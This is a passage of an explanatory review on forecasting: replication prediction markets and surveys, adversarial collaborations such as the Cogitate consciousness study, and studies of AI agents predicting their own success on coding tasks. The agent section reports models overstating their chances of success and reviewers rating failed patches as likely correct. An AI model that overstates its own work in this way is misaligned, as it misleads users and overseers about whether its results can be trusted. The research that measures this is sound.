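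## Replication forecasts and adversarial collaborations

A replication repeats a published study with new data to see whether the result appears again. Since 2012 several research teams have asked scientists to forecast the results of planned replications. In adversarial collaborations, scientists who disagree design an experiment together and write down in advance what each side expects. Both practices record predictions before anyone knows the result, so nobody can adjust them afterwards.

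### How a replication market works

For each planned replication, the organisers create a contract that pays $1 if the replication succeeds and nothing if it fails. Success usually means a statistically significant effect in the original direction, with a p-value below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. If the contract costs 55 cents, a trader who thinks the replication has a 70% chance of success expects to gain 15 cents by buying, and her purchase raises the price. A trader who thinks the chance is 40% sells, which lowers the price. Researchers read the final price as the group's probability, so 55 cents means 55%.

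In the markets that Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021) analyse in *Predicting replicability*, traders deal with a computer program that sets prices by a version of the logarithmic scoring rule. A trader who moves the price from p to r makes a profit of

b × ln(r/p) if the replication succeeds

b × ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if it fails

where b sets the size of the stakes and a negative profit is a loss. Suppose b is $100, the price is 55% and a trader believes 70%. If she moves the price to 70%, she expects to gain about $4.70. If she pushes it to 85%, she expects to lose about $2.50. She does best by moving the price to what she believes, provided she has enough money to do so.

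When traders have limited money, the market price can differ from their average belief. Suppose traders with equal budgets bet everything they have against each other. If 70% of them believe a replication has a 72% chance of success and the rest believe it has a 20% chance, the price settles at 70 cents, although the average belief is 56%. Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), who ran the first markets on a large set of replications, consider the price a reasonable guide when traders start with the same amount of money and make fairly small bets.

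A survey is simpler. Each participant states a probability for each replication, and the researchers average the answers.

### How accurate the forecasts were

In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber and colleagues report forecasts for 44 replications of studies from three leading psychology journals. Researchers traded in two rounds, 47 in the first and 45 in the second, with $100 each. They could not bet on replications they were helping to carry out. By publication, 41 replications were complete and 16 of them had succeeded.

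If a price above 50% counts as a forecast of success, the markets were right about 29 of the 41, or 71%. The traders had also filled in a survey beforehand, and their average answers were right about 23 of 40. Weighting the answers by the traders' self-rated expertise lowered that to 20, no better than chance.

Dreber and colleagues tested calibration by fitting a straight line to the outcomes:

chance of success = 0.995 × price − 0.167

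With perfect calibration, the line would have a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0. The researchers concluded that prices worked as probabilities, since the intercept of −0.167 could be due to chance. If the line is taken at face value, though, a finding priced at 55% has only a 38% chance of replicating.

Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 experiments for *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*. If a first attempt failed, they collected more data until they had a 90% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original. Thirteen experiments replicated, and the effects averaged about half their original size, according to the Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018). Prediction markets and a survey each correctly forecast whether the experiment would replicate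 in 18 of the 21 cases.

Gordon and colleagues combined these two projects with an economics project and Many Labs 2, in which many laboratories repeated the same psychology experiments. They had both kinds of forecast for 103 findings.

| Project | Findings | Average price | Replicated | Markets right | Surveys right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals | 40 | 56% | 38% | 70% | 58% |
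| Economics | 18 | 75% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Many Labs 2 | 24 | 64% | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| *Nature* and *Science* | 21 | 63% | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All | 103 | 63% | 49% | 73% | 66% |

The markets' lead of 7 percentage points over the surveys could be due to chance. But market prices were significantly closer to the outcomes than survey averages were, mainly because averaging pulls survey forecasts towards the middle. In economics, neither method did better than assuming every replication would succeed.

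Both methods overestimated how many findings would replicate, the markets by 14 percentage points and the surveys by 12. Market prices predicted that 31 findings would fail, and only three of those replicated. Of the 72 findings predicted to succeed, 25 failed. A low price was therefore a more reliable sign of failure than a high price was of success. Some of the 25 failures may be false negatives, because two of the projects chose samples large enough to detect the effect originally reported. If that effect was exaggerated, the samples may have been too small to detect the real one.

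Subtracting 14 points from every price would correct the average error, but it would have made the forecasts for *Nature* and *Science* worse, since those were almost exactly right on average. Nobody knows in advance whether the next project's prices will need the correction.

Forecasters were still too optimistic in 2019 and 2020, after several large replication projects had published disappointing results. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, asked researchers to forecast whether classic experiments in social psychology and decision making would replicate. The average market price was 70% and the average survey answer 65%, but 57% of the experiments replicated. Each method correctly predicted 18 of the 28 outcomes. The markets' Brier score was 0.22 and the survey's 0.24, while forecasting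 the final replication rate of 57% for every experiment would have scored 0.245. With so few experiments, the overestimate could be due to chance, although it is about the same size as in the earlier projects.

A decision market uses the forecasts to choose which studies to repeat. For *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister and colleagues (2025) had researchers trade on whether 41 online experiments would replicate, then repeated the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random. Ten of the top 12 replicated, compared with four of the bottom 12. The forecasts discriminated well, but this was an easier test than usual because most of the experiments the forecasters were least sure about were not repeated.

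### Forecasts for 3,000 papers

The largest forecasting effort so far was part of SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. SCORE aimed to find quick ways of judging how far to trust published social science. Two teams forecast the replicability of 3,000 papers. Replication Markets used surveys and markets, while repliCATS had small groups discuss each paper and then combined the members' estimates mathematically.

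*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* (Mody and colleagues, 2026) could check the forecasts against only 37 replications. Replication Markets predicted 73% of the outcomes correctly and repliCATS 68%, a difference of two papers. For a pair of papers of which only one had replicated, each team's forecasts would rank that one higher about 76% of the time.

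Three other SCORE teams tried to automate the forecasts. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems' forecasts somewhat resembled human ones but did not separate papers that replicated from papers that failed to. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge round 3 results* reports that in the first round of a later public competition, none of ten teams beat a Brier score of 0.25. In the second round, all 15 teams did so with their best models. Choosing each team's best model after the results are known inflates the second-round performance, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

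SCORE also shows how much calibration depends on the definition of success. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Tyner and colleagues retested claims from 164 papers. By the usual test of statistical significance, 49% of the papers replicated, but the rate ranged from 29% to 75% under 12 other criteria. A forecaster who gave every paper a 60% chance would be overconfident by some of these criteria and underconfident by others. Almenberg and colleagues warned about this problem in *An Experiment on Prediction Markets in Science* (2009). Because a single event can rarely settle whether a hypothesis is true, they suggested betting on the outcome of an experiment, judged by a rule everyone accepts beforehand.

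### From a price to a hypothesis

Dreber and colleagues nevertheless used their prices to estimate how likely the hypotheses were to be true. Suppose a price is 55%, the replication has a 90% chance of success if the hypothesis is true, and a false hypothesis has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If h is the probability that the hypothesis is true, then

0.9h + 0.025(1 − h) = 0.55

which gives h = 60%. The calculation can also go back to before the original study. If that study had an 80% chance of a significant result under a true hypothesis and a 5% chance under a false one, its result multiplied the odds by 16. Odds of 1.5 after the study mean odds of about 0.09 before it, or a probability of roughly 9%.

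Using the details of each study, Dreber and colleagues estimated that the median probability of a hypothesis being true was 8.8% before the original study, 56% after it and 98% after a successful replication. The first two figures depend on the market prices being calibrated. If the price in the example should have been 39%, the share of the psychology studies that replicated, the probability after the original study falls from 60% to 42%, and the probability before it falls from 9% to 4%.

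In a blog post with the same title as the paper, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2015) argued that the probability of such a hypothesis "being true" generally has no real meaning. An effect can be strong in one group of people, weak in another and absent in a third. In SCORE's replications the typical correlation was 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original papers, and someone could call many of those findings either true or false. Gelman's objection does not apply to forecasts of whether a particular replication will succeed.

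### What forecasters go by

The original p-value is an obvious cue to whether a finding will replicate. Gordon and colleagues found that 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of those with a higher one. These percentages imply that predicting success for the first group and failure for the second would have given the correct result for about 75 of the 103 findings. The markets also predicted about 75 correctly. Market prices still carried some extra information, since their correlation with the outcomes was 0.58, compared with 0.46 for this rule.

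Trading made the forecasts slightly worse in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* (2025), which set each opening price from the original p-value. The opening prices predicted 76% of the replications correctly and the final prices 69%. That is a difference of only two studies out of 29, but the traders clearly added little. Experienced forecasters and beginners also discussed the same claims in separate groups, and the experienced groups were no more accurate.

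Plausibility is another cue, and people can judge it without much training. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully* (2020), Hoogeveen and colleagues asked 233 people without a psychology doctorate whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. Those who read only a short description of each finding were right 59% of the time, compared with 67% for those who were also told how strong the original evidence was. The four findings that the group doubted most all failed to replicate.

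If forecasters depend heavily on the original evidence, they should do worse when there is none. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes in the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency's next-generation social science programme* covers 22 previously untested hypotheses, and its forecasters showed little ability to predict the results. This suggests that researchers are better at recognising weak evidence than at predicting how people will behave.

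### Agreeing on the test beforehand

A failed replication often leads to an argument about whether it was a fair test. Camerer and colleagues tried to prevent this by sending each plan to the original authors for comment. Before the experiments, no author told them they had chosen the wrong result to repeat. After seeing the data, one original team argued that a different comparison was more important, and another said it had never approved the plan. They may have been right, but an objection is less convincing when it is first made after the result is known.

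For a registered report, a journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers collect data, and promises to publish the paper whatever the result. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports.

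Part of the gap may reflect which studies researchers choose to register. More than half of the registered reports were replications, which researchers may attempt because they doubt the original result, but even among the others only about half of the hypotheses succeeded. The rest probably comes from ordinary papers. When a journal can reject a study for a disappointing result, the researchers may leave it unpublished or keep trying new analyses until one supports the hypothesis. A psychologist who learns from ordinary papers how often hypotheses succeed therefore sees a selective sample, much like the physician who sees X-rays only of feverish patients.

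### Rivals who design an experiment together

Kahneman worked with several of his critics, including Klein, and helped turn adversarial collaboration into a procedure. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) sets out the procedure and reports a test of it. The dispute was about a famous puzzle in which people read a description of Linda, an outspoken woman concerned about discrimination. Many judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. The first cannot be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

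Ralph Hertwig thought the mistake would disappear if researchers asked how many of 100 women like Linda fit each description. He also suspected that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as including everyone in either group. Kahneman disagreed. They planned experiments with several wordings, and Barbara Mellers acted as arbiter. The frequency question did not remove the mistake by itself. Hertwig's clearer wordings did, but only when the researchers also removed some irrelevant answer options. Each man could claim partial support, and they wrote separate interpretations.

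The procedure they recommend has several safeguards:

- The rivals say in advance which results would change their minds, at least a little, and how they would explain an unwelcome one. The arbiter records the answers, so nobody has to rely on memory.
- Everyone accepts that the first experiment will probably be inconclusive, and each side may propose a follow-up.
- The arbiter controls the data and can publish even if one side withdraws.

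A rival who helps to plan an experiment can point out a flaw while there is still time to fix it, whereas a reviewer at a conference comments only after it is finished.

### Testing two theories of consciousness

The best-known recent adversarial collaboration, run by the Cogitate Consortium, compared two theories of how the brain produces conscious experience. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that people become conscious of something when their brain broadcasts information about it widely, with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, central to this process. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way the parts of a system affect one another, and its supporters expect the crucial activity to be towards the back of the brain.

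Leading supporters of global neuronal workspace theory, including Stanislas Dehaene, and of integrated information theory, including Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, agreed on the design of the test and on what would count as a pass or a fail. Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. A consortium that favoured neither theory carried it out. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

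The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless symbols, each shown for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. They pressed a button only when they saw certain targets, so the researchers could study brain activity in response to images that people saw but did not have to report. One group lay in an fMRI scanner, which shows fairly precisely where activity occurs. A second had magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields and shows when activity occurs. The third group were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons.

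| Question | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about what the person sees? | In the prefrontal cortex as well as visual areas | At the back of the brain, with nothing added by the prefrontal cortex | Both regions distinguished kinds of image, but prefrontal activity did not show some other details, such as which way a face was turned |
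| How long does the activity last? | A burst when the image appears and another when it disappears | As long as the image is visible | Some areas at the back stayed active throughout; the prefrontal burst at the end was generally missing |
| Which areas synchronise? | Frontal and visual areas, briefly | Areas at the back, for as long as the image is visible | Frontal and visual areas did; the lasting synchronisation at the back was missing |

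Each theory therefore passed some tests and failed at least one that its supporters had considered important. For the workspace theory, the main failure was the missing burst when the image disappeared. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* points out that weak instruments can't explain this, because the same prefrontal sites responded strongly when images appeared, and other areas responded clearly when images disappeared. For integrated information theory, the missing synchronisation is serious because the theory is about connections between areas, and lasting activity alone does not show that the areas were working together.

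The consortium did not declare a winner. It followed the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who argued that one failed prediction rarely refutes a theory, because supporters can give up a secondary assumption and keep the core. On this view, a theory loses credibility when its supporters repeatedly have to give up such assumptions without predicting anything new.

Both sides can defend their theories by giving up secondary assumptions. Supporters of the workspace theory have published their own interpretation of the data. One possible defence is that participants had no reason to notice when an image vanished, so the brain had nothing new to broadcast. Supporters of integrated information theory could say that doctors place electrodes where patients need them, so the recordings missed the synchronisation. Either defence could be correct, but both were available when the two sides agreed on the predictions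 and would have carried more weight then.

### Who changes their mind

Critics of adversarial collaboration can point out that participants rarely change their minds. Hertwig and Kahneman still disagreed at the end of their collaboration. In a 2022 lecture on the subject, Kahneman said that, to a first approximation, people do not change their minds about anything that matters. In 2023, Koch conceded a bet he had made 25 years earlier with the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would by then have found a clear sign of consciousness in the brain. He handed over a case of wine at the meeting where the consortium presented its first results, but he did not give up integrated information theory.

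Some collaborations have ended in agreement. In the 1980s Gary Latham and Miriam Erez got opposite results on whether people work harder towards goals they have helped to set. With Edwin Locke as the neutral party, they designed experiments together and traced much of the conflict to differences in how they had given the instructions. Kahneman had found that happiness stops rising with income above a certain level, while Matthew Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. Their joint analysis, *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), found the plateau only among the least happy people, and both accepted this.

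These disputes were about conflicting results, and each side was partly right. It is harder to concede that a theory one has worked on for decades is wrong. Successful collaborations may also be easier to find than unsuccessful ones, since rivals who fall out while planning an experiment have nothing to publish.

A small change of mind can be the right response to a failed prediction. Suppose a theory gives a result an 80% chance, its rival gives the same result 30%, and the result does not appear. Its absence divides the odds on the theory by 3.5. An undecided onlooker should drop from 50% to 22%, while a supporter who was 95% sure should drop only to 84%. The supporter has given the evidence the same weight as the onlooker did, even though she will seem stubborn.

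But if she decided afterwards that her theory had only ever given the result a 40% chance, the evidence would barely count and she would stay at 94%. Writing the prediction down beforehand makes this harder. But the Cogitate predictions were pass-or-fail, with no record of how surprised each side would be by a failure, so supporters can still decide how much the failures matter.

Defenders of adversarial collaboration reply that it mainly benefits the people watching. Replications provide some evidence for this. *Psychologists Update Their Beliefs About Effect Sizes After Replication Studies* (McDiarmid, Tullett and colleagues, 2021) surveyed psychologists about several effects before and after four large replication projects. The psychologists changed their beliefs about as much as they had said they would, but less than they should have under a statistical model that assumed they trusted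 the results. Those with a personal stake in an effect did not change their minds noticeably less than the others. But a replication tests whether one effect exists, so its result is easier to interpret than the result of testing a theory of consciousness.

Outside researchers can also reject the test. In September 2023, 124 researchers signed an open letter that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. They accepted that the consortium had done its experiments skilfully, but argued that the predictions came from particular supporters and did not follow from the theory's central ideas. If so, neither a pass nor a fail is strong evidence about the theory. The agreement between the rivals does not resolve this objection, because it shows only that the supporters thought the predictions followed.

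Further experiments can test the excuses made for earlier results. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a new comparison of the same theories in monkeys and mice. Supporters of both theories again co-wrote the paper. Researchers can choose where to place electrodes in animals, so a missing signal would be harder to blame on gaps in coverage.

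## AI agents predicting their own success

The replication projects took years to produce a few dozen outcomes, but software tasks produce them much faster. A researcher gives a language model a programming task, asks for the probability that it will succeed, and then runs automatic tests that the model's code either passes or fails. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) checked models on hundreds of tasks at a time, and no run took more than six hours. The tests have to be right, because a faulty test that rejects correct code makes a model look more overconfident than it is.

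Many of these models work as agents. They carry out a task in many steps, such as reading files, running commands and editing code, and respond to the result of each step. Users have to decide which tasks to give an agent and how carefully to check the results. Good estimates of the agent's chance of success would help with both decisions.

Researchers can also test a single estimate by having a model attempt the same task many times, whereas a weather forecaster sees each day only once. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) had three models attempt each task 32 times. On one task, the small model Qwen3.5-9B estimated an 88% chance of success, then failed all 32 attempts.

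### Two more measures

Studies of AI models usually report discrimination as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every success had a higher estimate than every failure.

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. As for a reliability diagram, the researcher sorts the estimates into bands, often ten. The ECE is the average gap between estimate and success rate, weighted by the number of estimates in each band:

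ECE = Σ (nₖ/N) × |average estimate in band k − success rate in band k|

Here nₖ is the number of estimates in band k and N is the total. The four forecasters from the first section, who judged the same hundred cases, would score as follows.

| Forecaster | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Says 80% or 20% | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Says 70% or 30% | 0 | 0.70 |
| Says 100% or 0% | 0.30 | 0.70 |
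| Always says 50% | 0 | 0.50 |

AUROC depends only on the order of the estimates, so it is the same for the first three forecasters. ECE ignores how well the estimates separate successes from failures, so the person who always says 50% gets a perfect score. An AUROC of 1 may also be impossible, because if a model's success on each task depends partly on luck, even perfect knowledge of its chances will not separate every success from every failure.

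### Estimates before the work starts

In their first experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench collection. They warned the models that a failure would be very costly. Every model overestimated its success rate. For most models, the estimates were still better than chance at separating the tasks they solved from the ones they failed (an AUROC above 0.5).

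Newer and larger models were not generally better at predicting their own success. Among the Claude models, though, the more capable ones were less overconfident and seemed better at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail. The researchers had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before estimating its chances. The results therefore may not apply to models that are allowed to reason first.

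Suvarna and colleagues tested more recent models in October 2026. GLM-5.2 is one of the strongest models with public weights, Qwen3.5-9B is small enough to run on a consumer device, and Tmax-9B is Qwen3.5-9B with further training. The tasks, such as configuring a server or repairing a program, came from two collections, TBLite and the harder Terminal-Bench 2.1. Each model saw only the task description before giving its estimate.

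| Model and tasks | Success rate | Average estimate | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, TBLite | 73% | about 86% | 13 points |
| Tmax-9B, TBLite | 55% | about 77% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, TBLite | 42% | about 80% | 38 points |
| GLM-5.2, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 62% | about 77% | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 32% | about 56% | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 22% | about 63% | 41 points |

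On TBLite, the three models gave similar estimates of their own success, between 77% and 86%, but their actual success rates ranged from 42% to 73%. GLM-5.2 was less overconfident mainly because it solved more tasks. As models improve on a fixed set of tasks, they have less room to be overconfident. The best systems solve 87.4% of Terminal-Bench 2.1, so they could not be overconfident by more than 12.6 points on average, even if they claimed certainty every time. This may partly explain why the Claude models' overconfidence has fallen.

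The models gave lower estimates of their success on harder tasks. Their success rates were 10 to 24 points lower on the harder collection than on the easier one, and their estimates were about 9 to 22 points lower. The physicians in Meyer's study, by contrast, were almost as confident on difficult cases as on easy ones.

### Learning from nine contracts

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues made failure costly. They offered each model nine programming contracts, one at a time. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned $1 if its code passed the tests and lost $1 if the code failed. The earlier contracts and their results remained in the conversation, so the model could take them into account.

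The researchers chose the tasks so that a model could solve half of them on average. They found 271 easy tasks that all the models had solved and 193 hard tasks that all had failed, and used every possible sequence of nine easy and hard tasks, 512 in all. A model that accepted every contract would make no profit on average, while one that perfectly predicted its success would make 50 cents per contract.

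GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates as failures accumulated. It kept accepting most contracts and made almost nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 (the October 2024 version) was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved substantially, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models. Every model was still overconfident at the ninth contract.

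The successful models mostly became more selective, rather than better at telling which tasks they could do. Suppose a model at first accepts 95% of the tasks it can solve and 85% of those it can't. It makes 0.5 × 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.85, or 5 cents per contract. If it keeps the same ranking of tasks, and therefore the same AUROC, but raises its standard and accepts 70% of the first group and 30% of the second, it makes 20 cents per contract.

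Claude Sonnet 3.5's estimates fell much less than its acceptance rate, because it accepted contracts only when its estimate was high. To maximise average profit, a model should accept any contract with more than a 50% chance of success. All the models were more cautious than this, but each applied its own threshold consistently. A high threshold can make up for inflated estimates. A model that overstates its chances by 25 points and accepts only above 75% makes the same decisions as a calibrated model that accepts above 50%.

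Even a model that updates correctly may remain overconfident after eight results. Suppose it expects to solve 80% of tasks, and holds this expectation as firmly as if it had solved eight of ten earlier tasks. Four successes and four failures should then lower its estimate only to (8 + 4)/(10 + 8), or 67%. But models whose estimates barely moved should still have lowered them more, especially as the instructions told them to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

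The models also saw results only for the contracts they accepted, so a model that became too cautious after a few early failures had little chance to correct itself.

### Estimates while the work is under way

Barkan and colleagues expected AI agents to get better at predicting their success as they worked on a task, as programmers usually do. In their third experiment, ten models worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, and estimated their chance of success after each action. They could take up to 70 actions.

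Only four of the ten models were significantly better at distinguishing tasks they would solve from tasks they would fail after finishing than after their first action. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. They quickly gained confidence on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their AUROC, but then slowly gained confidence on tasks they failed too. GPT-4o, the weakest model, was the only one that became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before acting, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did no better than the rest.

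Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that confidence fell as the work progressed. They showed a second agent, built on the same model, the record of the work when it was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. With Claude Opus 4.5, the average estimate of success fell from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, below the 27% of tasks that the model solved. But the estimates fell about as much for successful attempts as for failures, and for Claude they fell slightly more for the successes, by 46 points compared with 38.

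The two studies' results may differ because the second agent was instructed to look for signs of confusion, while the models in the other study judged their own progress without such a prompt. In both studies, average confidence changed a lot during the work, but these changes were often poor predictors of whether the agent would succeed.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (June 2026) also found that agents are overconfident, and concluded that their estimates are useful for ranking but not as probabilities. It suggests that agents tend to justify an action once they have committed to it. This could explain why the Claude Sonnet models grow more confident, but not why models are already overconfident before they start.

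### Reviewing finished work

Kaddour and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether agents could judge completed work. They used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose solutions change an average of 107 lines of code in about four files. One agent wrote each solution, called a patch, and others built on the same model estimated the chance that it worked. Some saw only the task and the original code. Others reviewed the finished patch and were told either to judge whether it was correct or to look for bugs first. None could run the tests.

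| Model | Actual success | Estimate before the work | Ordinary review | Bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The agents' errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, agents gave at least a 70% chance of success to 62% of the patches that failed, but they gave less than a 30% chance to only 11% of the patches that worked.

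Even the bug-finding reviews were less accurate than forecasting each model's overall success rate for every patch. Giving every GPT patch a 35% chance would have produced a Brier score of 0.23, where lower is better, compared with 0.31 for GPT's bug-finding reviewers. The corresponding scores were 0.20 and 0.26 for Claude, and 0.17 and 0.51 for Gemini.

Seeing the patch did not help the ordinary reviewers tell successful patches from failed ones. For all three models, the agents that saw only the task had a slightly higher AUROC. With GPT, for example, they scored 0.62 and the reviewers 0.58. With 100 tasks, such differences could easily be due to chance, but the reviewers had far more relevant information and should have done clearly better. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking patch reassured them. In one case where the patch failed, an agent that had seen only the task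 doubted that the programmer would find the right name for a browser setting, and gave a 45% chance of success. The reviewer of the finished patch thought the logic seemed sound and gave 82%.

The researchers also used 25 tasks to check whether reviewers favoured their own model's work. GPT reviewers rated GPT's patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini reviewers also rated GPT's patches higher, by 19 points. Reviewers were overconfident in every combination of reviewing model and patch-writing model, so favouritism cannot be the main cause.

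Reviewers did better in experiments by Suvarna and colleagues, who had them pick the best of 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at the same TBLite task. The reviewers were given the whole record of each attempt, including error messages and the output of any tests the agent had run.

| How the attempt was chosen | Share of chosen attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| At random | 42.0% |
| By Qwen3.5-9B | 54.2% |
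| By Tmax-9B | 55.4% |
| By GLM-5.2 | 64.6% |
| By a perfect reviewer | 85.0% |

GLM-5.2 achieved about half of the possible improvement, and at least that share when it chose among attempts by the other models as well as its own. The fuller record may have helped, but the models and tasks also differed from those in the other study. Finished work could still badly mislead Qwen3.5-9B. On one task, it gave itself an 18% chance beforehand and succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts, but afterwards it judged that 31 had succeeded.

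### Whether looking for bugs added information

Bug-finding reviews had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than ordinary reviews for all three models. ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But when estimates are nearly 40 points too high, anything that lowers them will improve calibration, including subtracting ten points from every estimate. If the reviewers learned more about the patches, their estimates should have fallen further for bad patches than for good ones.

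| Model | Fall for patches that worked | Fall for patches that failed | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 0.09 |

GPT's estimates fell almost equally, and its AUROC went from 0.58 to 0.55. The instruction to look for bugs seems to have had the same effect as Friedman's two minutes of training, which made officials more cautious without teaching them anything about the questions.

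Kaddour and colleagues confirmed this by correcting the ordinary GPT reviews with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to past estimates and results, then uses it to convert each new estimate into a probability. Platt scaling keeps the estimates in the same order, so it cannot improve discrimination. The correction reduced the ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding reviews.

An ECE of 0.01 is suspiciously good. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave a 35% chance to each of 100 new tasks would typically be off by about four points through luck. The researchers do not report whether they fitted and tested the curve on different tasks. If they used the same tasks, the method would automatically match the average estimate to the success rate, so estimates that were almost all around 35% would have an ECE near zero. The correction might therefore work less well on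 new tasks. The estimates fell by nearly the same amount for good and bad patches, which is better evidence that GPT's bug-finding reviews added little.

The Claude and Gemini reviews are more promising. Claude's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64 and Gemini's from 0.51 to 0.57, as one would expect if the reviewers had found real faults. Neither difference in the table is statistically significant, but only 27 of Claude's patches and 22 of Gemini's had worked, which makes a modest effect hard to detect. If the differences stayed the same size, they would reach significance at the 0.05 level with about 130 tasks for Claude and 210 for Gemini. That experiment would be cheap, since a bug-finding review cost 52 cents.

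In one case, a one-line patch was supposed to make a library catalogue return an extra field. An ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of working. The bug-finding reviewer traced the code further, saw that a later function would still leave the field out, and gave it a 25% chance. The patch failed. The bug-finding reviewer clearly learned something by tracing the code, but one example can't show how often that happens.

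Bug-finding reviews also took more steps, an average of 23.4 compared with 12.7 for ordinary reviews. Some of the gain for Claude and Gemini may have come from the extra reading rather than the adversarial instruction. A fairer comparison would give ordinary reviewers the same number of steps.

Instead of choosing between the two methods, a user could apply a statistical correction to the bug-finding reviews, but the correction has to come from similar tasks. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) tested corrections on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. A correction fitted to other MMLU questions reduced the error score from 0.233 to 0.137, and one fitted to a harder version of the test worked nearly as well. The same method fitted to PopQA, a set of short factual questions, raised the error to 0.439. Correcting an agent's estimates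 with results from a different kind of work could likewise make them worse.

### Signals other than a stated probability

A model may give more useful answers to questions that don't mention confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, complete 38 kinds of task. After each answer, the models rated seven qualities from 1 to 10, including their confidence, the effort the task required and their ability to do it.

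For most models, their own ratings of effort or ability predicted failure better than their confidence did. On the harder tasks, the best rating's AUROC, on a 100-point scale, was about 7 points higher than confidence's for commercial models and 9 points higher for open ones. Picking the best of seven ratings after seeing the results exaggerates this advantage. But effort was most often the best predictor, and it was also less over-optimistic than confidence. A model's reports of effort can be useful predictors even if they don't describe anything it experiences.

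In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) predicted agents' success from the numbers a model computes internally as it works, instead of asking the model. They trained simple predictors on these numbers for three small open models, which wrote commands, database queries and Python code. The predictors were better calibrated than methods that used only the models' visible output. This approach requires access to a model's internals, which users of most commercial models do not have.

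### Training models on outcomes

Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this encourages guessing. A model with a 5% chance of being right loses nothing by answering, and the reward doesn't penalize it for sounding certain.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) combines the usual reward with a proper scoring rule. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and with the Brier score the reward is

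c − (q − c)²

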